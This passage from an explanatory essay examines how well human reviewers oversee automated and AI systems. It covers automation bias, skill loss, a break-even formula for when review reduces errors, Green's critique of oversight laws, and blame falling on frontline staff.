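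People also become less attentive when a system keeps getting things right, because checking seems a waste of time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One had checked the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Checking less can be sensible, since nobody can check everything, but someone who has stopped looking may not notice when to start again. One user became more careful only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

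### Loss of skill

A supervisor who pays full attention may still be unable to help because they have forgotten how to do the task. Kaber and Endsley list this loss of skill as a separate problem with automation. It matters most when the machine fails and a person has to take over.

Their own experiment could not measure skill loss, because its trials lasted ten minutes each and skills fade over months or years. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI", but that is one person's impression. The worry is especially plausible for reviewers, because staff who spend years approving a program's results get little practice at reaching their own results, and new staff may never have learned how.

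### Deference to the machine

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Kaber and Endsley describe a crew at Detroit in 1987 who relied on a system that should have warned them that the wings were not set for take-off. The system failed, the crew did not check, and only one person survived the crash.

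People may also follow a wrong instruction. In one aviation study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would not. In another, a second crew member in the cockpit made no difference to automation bias.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

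*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a test in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could change their minds. The key question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI system's side of that line, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38.

The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of the 560 assessments. The experts must have followed misleading advice more than 7% of the time when they received it, because in many assessments the AI system was right or agreed with them, so they could not make this mistake. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

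*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked debt cases in which the debtor had not responded to the court. They had to confirm details such as the date of the last payment and whether the creditor owned the debt. When the AI system's recommendation was wrong, people who saw it generally did a little worse than people who worked without it.

Police in London used live facial recognition to find wanted people. They judged the software's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches were, according to Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

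Reviewers can defer to a system even when they doubt its recommendation. The EDPS notes that some fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right, and that others feel unqualified to question a system that handles specialised data.

### Nothing to compare the answer with

A sceptical reviewer still needs information that could show the answer is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 people who did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent gave each person three kinds of code: correct code, code with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and code with a fault that the checks did not detect.

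Participants readily noticed the faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed faults that didn't make a check fail, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault. Others saw evidence of the fault but misread it. The researchers also recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their pulse changed, and concluded that people can feel vigilant without being so.

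When the checks failed, participants only had to respond to a problem the software had already found, but to find a fault the checks missed, they had to think of a new test and run it. The maintainers in METR's study did better than the automatic tests partly because they knew their projects well, whereas these participants were judging code for an assigned task.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work. Such supervision would give reviewers more information, but it would also require prolonged monitoring, which people do badly.

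Some public officials have caught a system's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Software scores how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Green cites an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues that found staff overrode many of the software's errors. Perhaps the staff did well because they knew what the caller had reported and did not have to rely on the score. The Michigan examiners who had to follow the same logic trees as MiDAS lacked that advantage.

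### Accepting advice that fits a prior belief

Reviewers can also accept the machine's advice when it supports what they already think and find reasons to reject it when it doesn't. This differs from deference because the resulting errors come from the reviewer's beliefs, and the score makes them look more objective.

Green and Chen ran experiments in which people made predictions with the help of risk scores, like those American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The scores made people's predictions more accurate. But when people departed from a score, they were usually wrong to do so, and they showed racial bias in how they used the scores. In a later experiment, laypeople made simulated court decisions, and seeing a score led them to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations without realising it.

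Judges often override software recommendations to release defendants before trial. In several places, they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Equal scores don't prove that two cases are alike, since judges see facts that the score doesn't include. Still, a judge who expects some defendants to be dangerous can cite a high score as evidence and dismiss a low one as a limitation of the software.

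### When people and software do better together

The most encouraging results come from medicine. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 32 observations, pathologists became less accurate after using the system, and they clearly adopted its mistake in only 12 of these. Their accuracy improved more often than it declined. The system's low error rate helps to explain this, because it gave pathologists few chances to follow bad advice.

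The trial compares pathologists with and without AI assistance, which is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software. An agency that wants to know whether a reviewer makes an automated system safer needs to compare the system alone against the system plus a reviewer.

The two comparisons can give different answers. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises three randomised trials with doctors. In the first, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, GPT-4 helped doctors make better decisions about patient care, but they took longer. In the third, from 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Neither of the later trials showed that doctors using AI reliably did better than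 the AI alone.

Green and Chen found in one experiment that asking people to commit to an answer before they see the software's can improve results. But the tumour experts had also given their own estimates first, and some still abandoned correct answers.

Explanations have helped reviewers less than one might expect. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures explained the recommendations. Other studies cited by Green found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Unlike a refused borrower, who can compare an explanation with their own life, a reviewer often knows only what is on the screen.

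These experiments may not predict what happens in an office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures of success. Real reviewers may be more careful because the results matter, or less careful because they have many more files to read.

### The break-even condition

Whether review reduces errors depends on the system as well as the reviewer. Suppose the system makes errors at rate e. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also wrongly reverses a share f of the correct decisions. Review removes e × c of error and adds (1 − e) × f, so it helps only when:

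e × c > (1 − e) × f

If a system is wrong 2% of the time, it makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors but wrongly reverses only 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions would remove 100 errors and add 196. The total would rise from 200 errors to 296, and the error rate from 2% to 2.96%.

Even a reviewer who caught all 200 errors would introduce 196 new ones. The same reviewer would be much more useful checking a worse system, as the table shows.

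| System's error rate | Error removed (points) | Error added (points) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.98 | 2.48% |
| 2% | 1.00 | 1.96 | 2.96% |
| 10% | 5.00 | 1.80 | 6.80% |
| 40% | 20.00 | 1.20 | 21.20% |

With these figures for c and f, the break-even error rate is about 3.8%. Michigan later reversed 85% of the findings its software had made alone, so almost any reviewer with independent judgement would have improved them.

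How often a reviewer overrides the software is a poor measure of whether review helps. In the example, the reviewer overrides 296 of 10,000 decisions, and about a third of those overrides are correct. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. Under such guidance, this reviewer would look more independent than one who never intervened, even though never intervening would leave fewer people with wrong decisions.

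The formula counts every error equally, but people may consider some errors worse than others. If the 100 corrected errors were false accusations of fraud and the 196 new ones were frauds that went unpunished, many people would think the review worthwhile. To account for this difference, each side of the inequality should be multiplied by the harm that one error of its kind does.

An agency can also send the reviewer only the doubtful cases. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions as uncertain, and 150 of its 200 errors are among them. The same reviewer would correct 75 errors and introduce 17 new ones, which would reduce the total to 142. This works only if the software can identify its doubtful cases, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often can't detect their own limits.

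To estimate c and f, an agency can mix cases with known answers into a reviewer's ordinary work, but some decisions don't have an agreed answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring software whose maker measures fairness with statistics, while European discrimination law depends more on context. When a reviewer rejects the software's recommendation, people who disagree about fairness will also disagree about whether the reviewer was right.

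### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring a human reviewer can make things worse even if the reviewer does no harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, the standard that drivers used against Uber. Ten of the 41 documents concern American risk scores, so the set is not a representative sample of the world's rules.

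Green argues that these policies assume people can do something most of the evidence suggests they can't. This assumption makes poor software easier to adopt. When critics object that a system is inaccurate or biased, the agency replies that a person makes the final decision. That reply weakens the objection, the agency adopts the system, and the reviewer fails to correct the faults critics had identified.

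Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of being arrested again. The court let judges consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the score can't change a sentence, judges have no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its errors still apply.

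Green would put the burden on the agency before it starts using the software. It would have to publish a report answering several questions:

- Is this a use that should be banned outright, as Green believes police facial recognition should be?
- How much does the decision depend on individual circumstances that fixed rules can't anticipate?
- Have rigorous tests shown that the software is accurate and fair?
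- If a person is supposed to oversee it, is there evidence that people can do so and that the combination improves decisions?

To answer the last question, the agency would run experiments, first with members of the public and then with the employees who would do the job. It would also have to plan how to monitor the staff afterwards, for example by checking whether they override the software more often for one racial group. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

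### Replies, and the value of a hearing

Human oversight may work better in some settings than Green's evidence suggests, and Green expects that better design could improve it somewhat. The Allegheny staff caught many errors, and the lung pathologists rarely adopted the AI system's mistakes. Green's proposal allows for these cases, since an agency with good results could present them.

Green's proposal is harder to defend when nobody has evidence either way. He would then usually leave the decision to people alone, but few agencies have had to prove that their officials decide well without software. If the officials are worse than the system they might have used, their mistakes will hurt people while the agency runs its tests. The tests may also mislead, because the staff know that someone is watching them.

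Another reply is that human involvement has value apart from accuracy. A person about to lose a benefit may want to explain what happened to someone who can understand it. At a hearing, an official has to listen, give reasons and take responsibility for the answer, and can make an exception for circumstances that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Green accepts part of this. He cites the argument that justice for individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context, and research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. But he thinks a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

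The break-even formula leaves out the value of a hearing, so a hearing could be worth having even if it changed few results. This argument doesn't support reviews like Cigna's, where doctors signed denials in batches without hearing from the patients, who got none of these benefits. A hearing also loses much of its value if the official can't change the result. A sensible compromise would be to offer a hearing to anyone who wants one and use random audits to find the errors that nobody contests.

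### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't prevent a failure can still be blamed for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the organisation that chose and designed the system.

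Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they did not choose the software.

Companies can shift the blame to the software or to people. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare, the airline argued in 2024 that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Workday, which makes software that employers use to screen job applicants, says that people make the decisions.

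Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. On 22 June 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco allowed his class action to proceed (Montgomery, 2026, *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*). The plaintiffs claim that Workday's tools broke California civil rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly by using signs of disability such as gaps in work history. Workday replies that its software only evaluates qualifications and that the employer chooses whom to hire.

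Montgomery argues that this defence overstates the employer's role, because recruiters see a recommendation but not the reasoning behind it, and the system encourages them to work quickly. That may be true of many recruiters, but it would have to be shown for the employers that rejected Mobley. Blaming the employer also differs somewhat from what Elish described, because an employer that bought the software has far more power than a recruiter who has to use it. The same judge had earlier allowed a claim that a software company can share liability when an employer delegates part of the hiring process to it. The June ruling let the case continue without deciding whether Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone.
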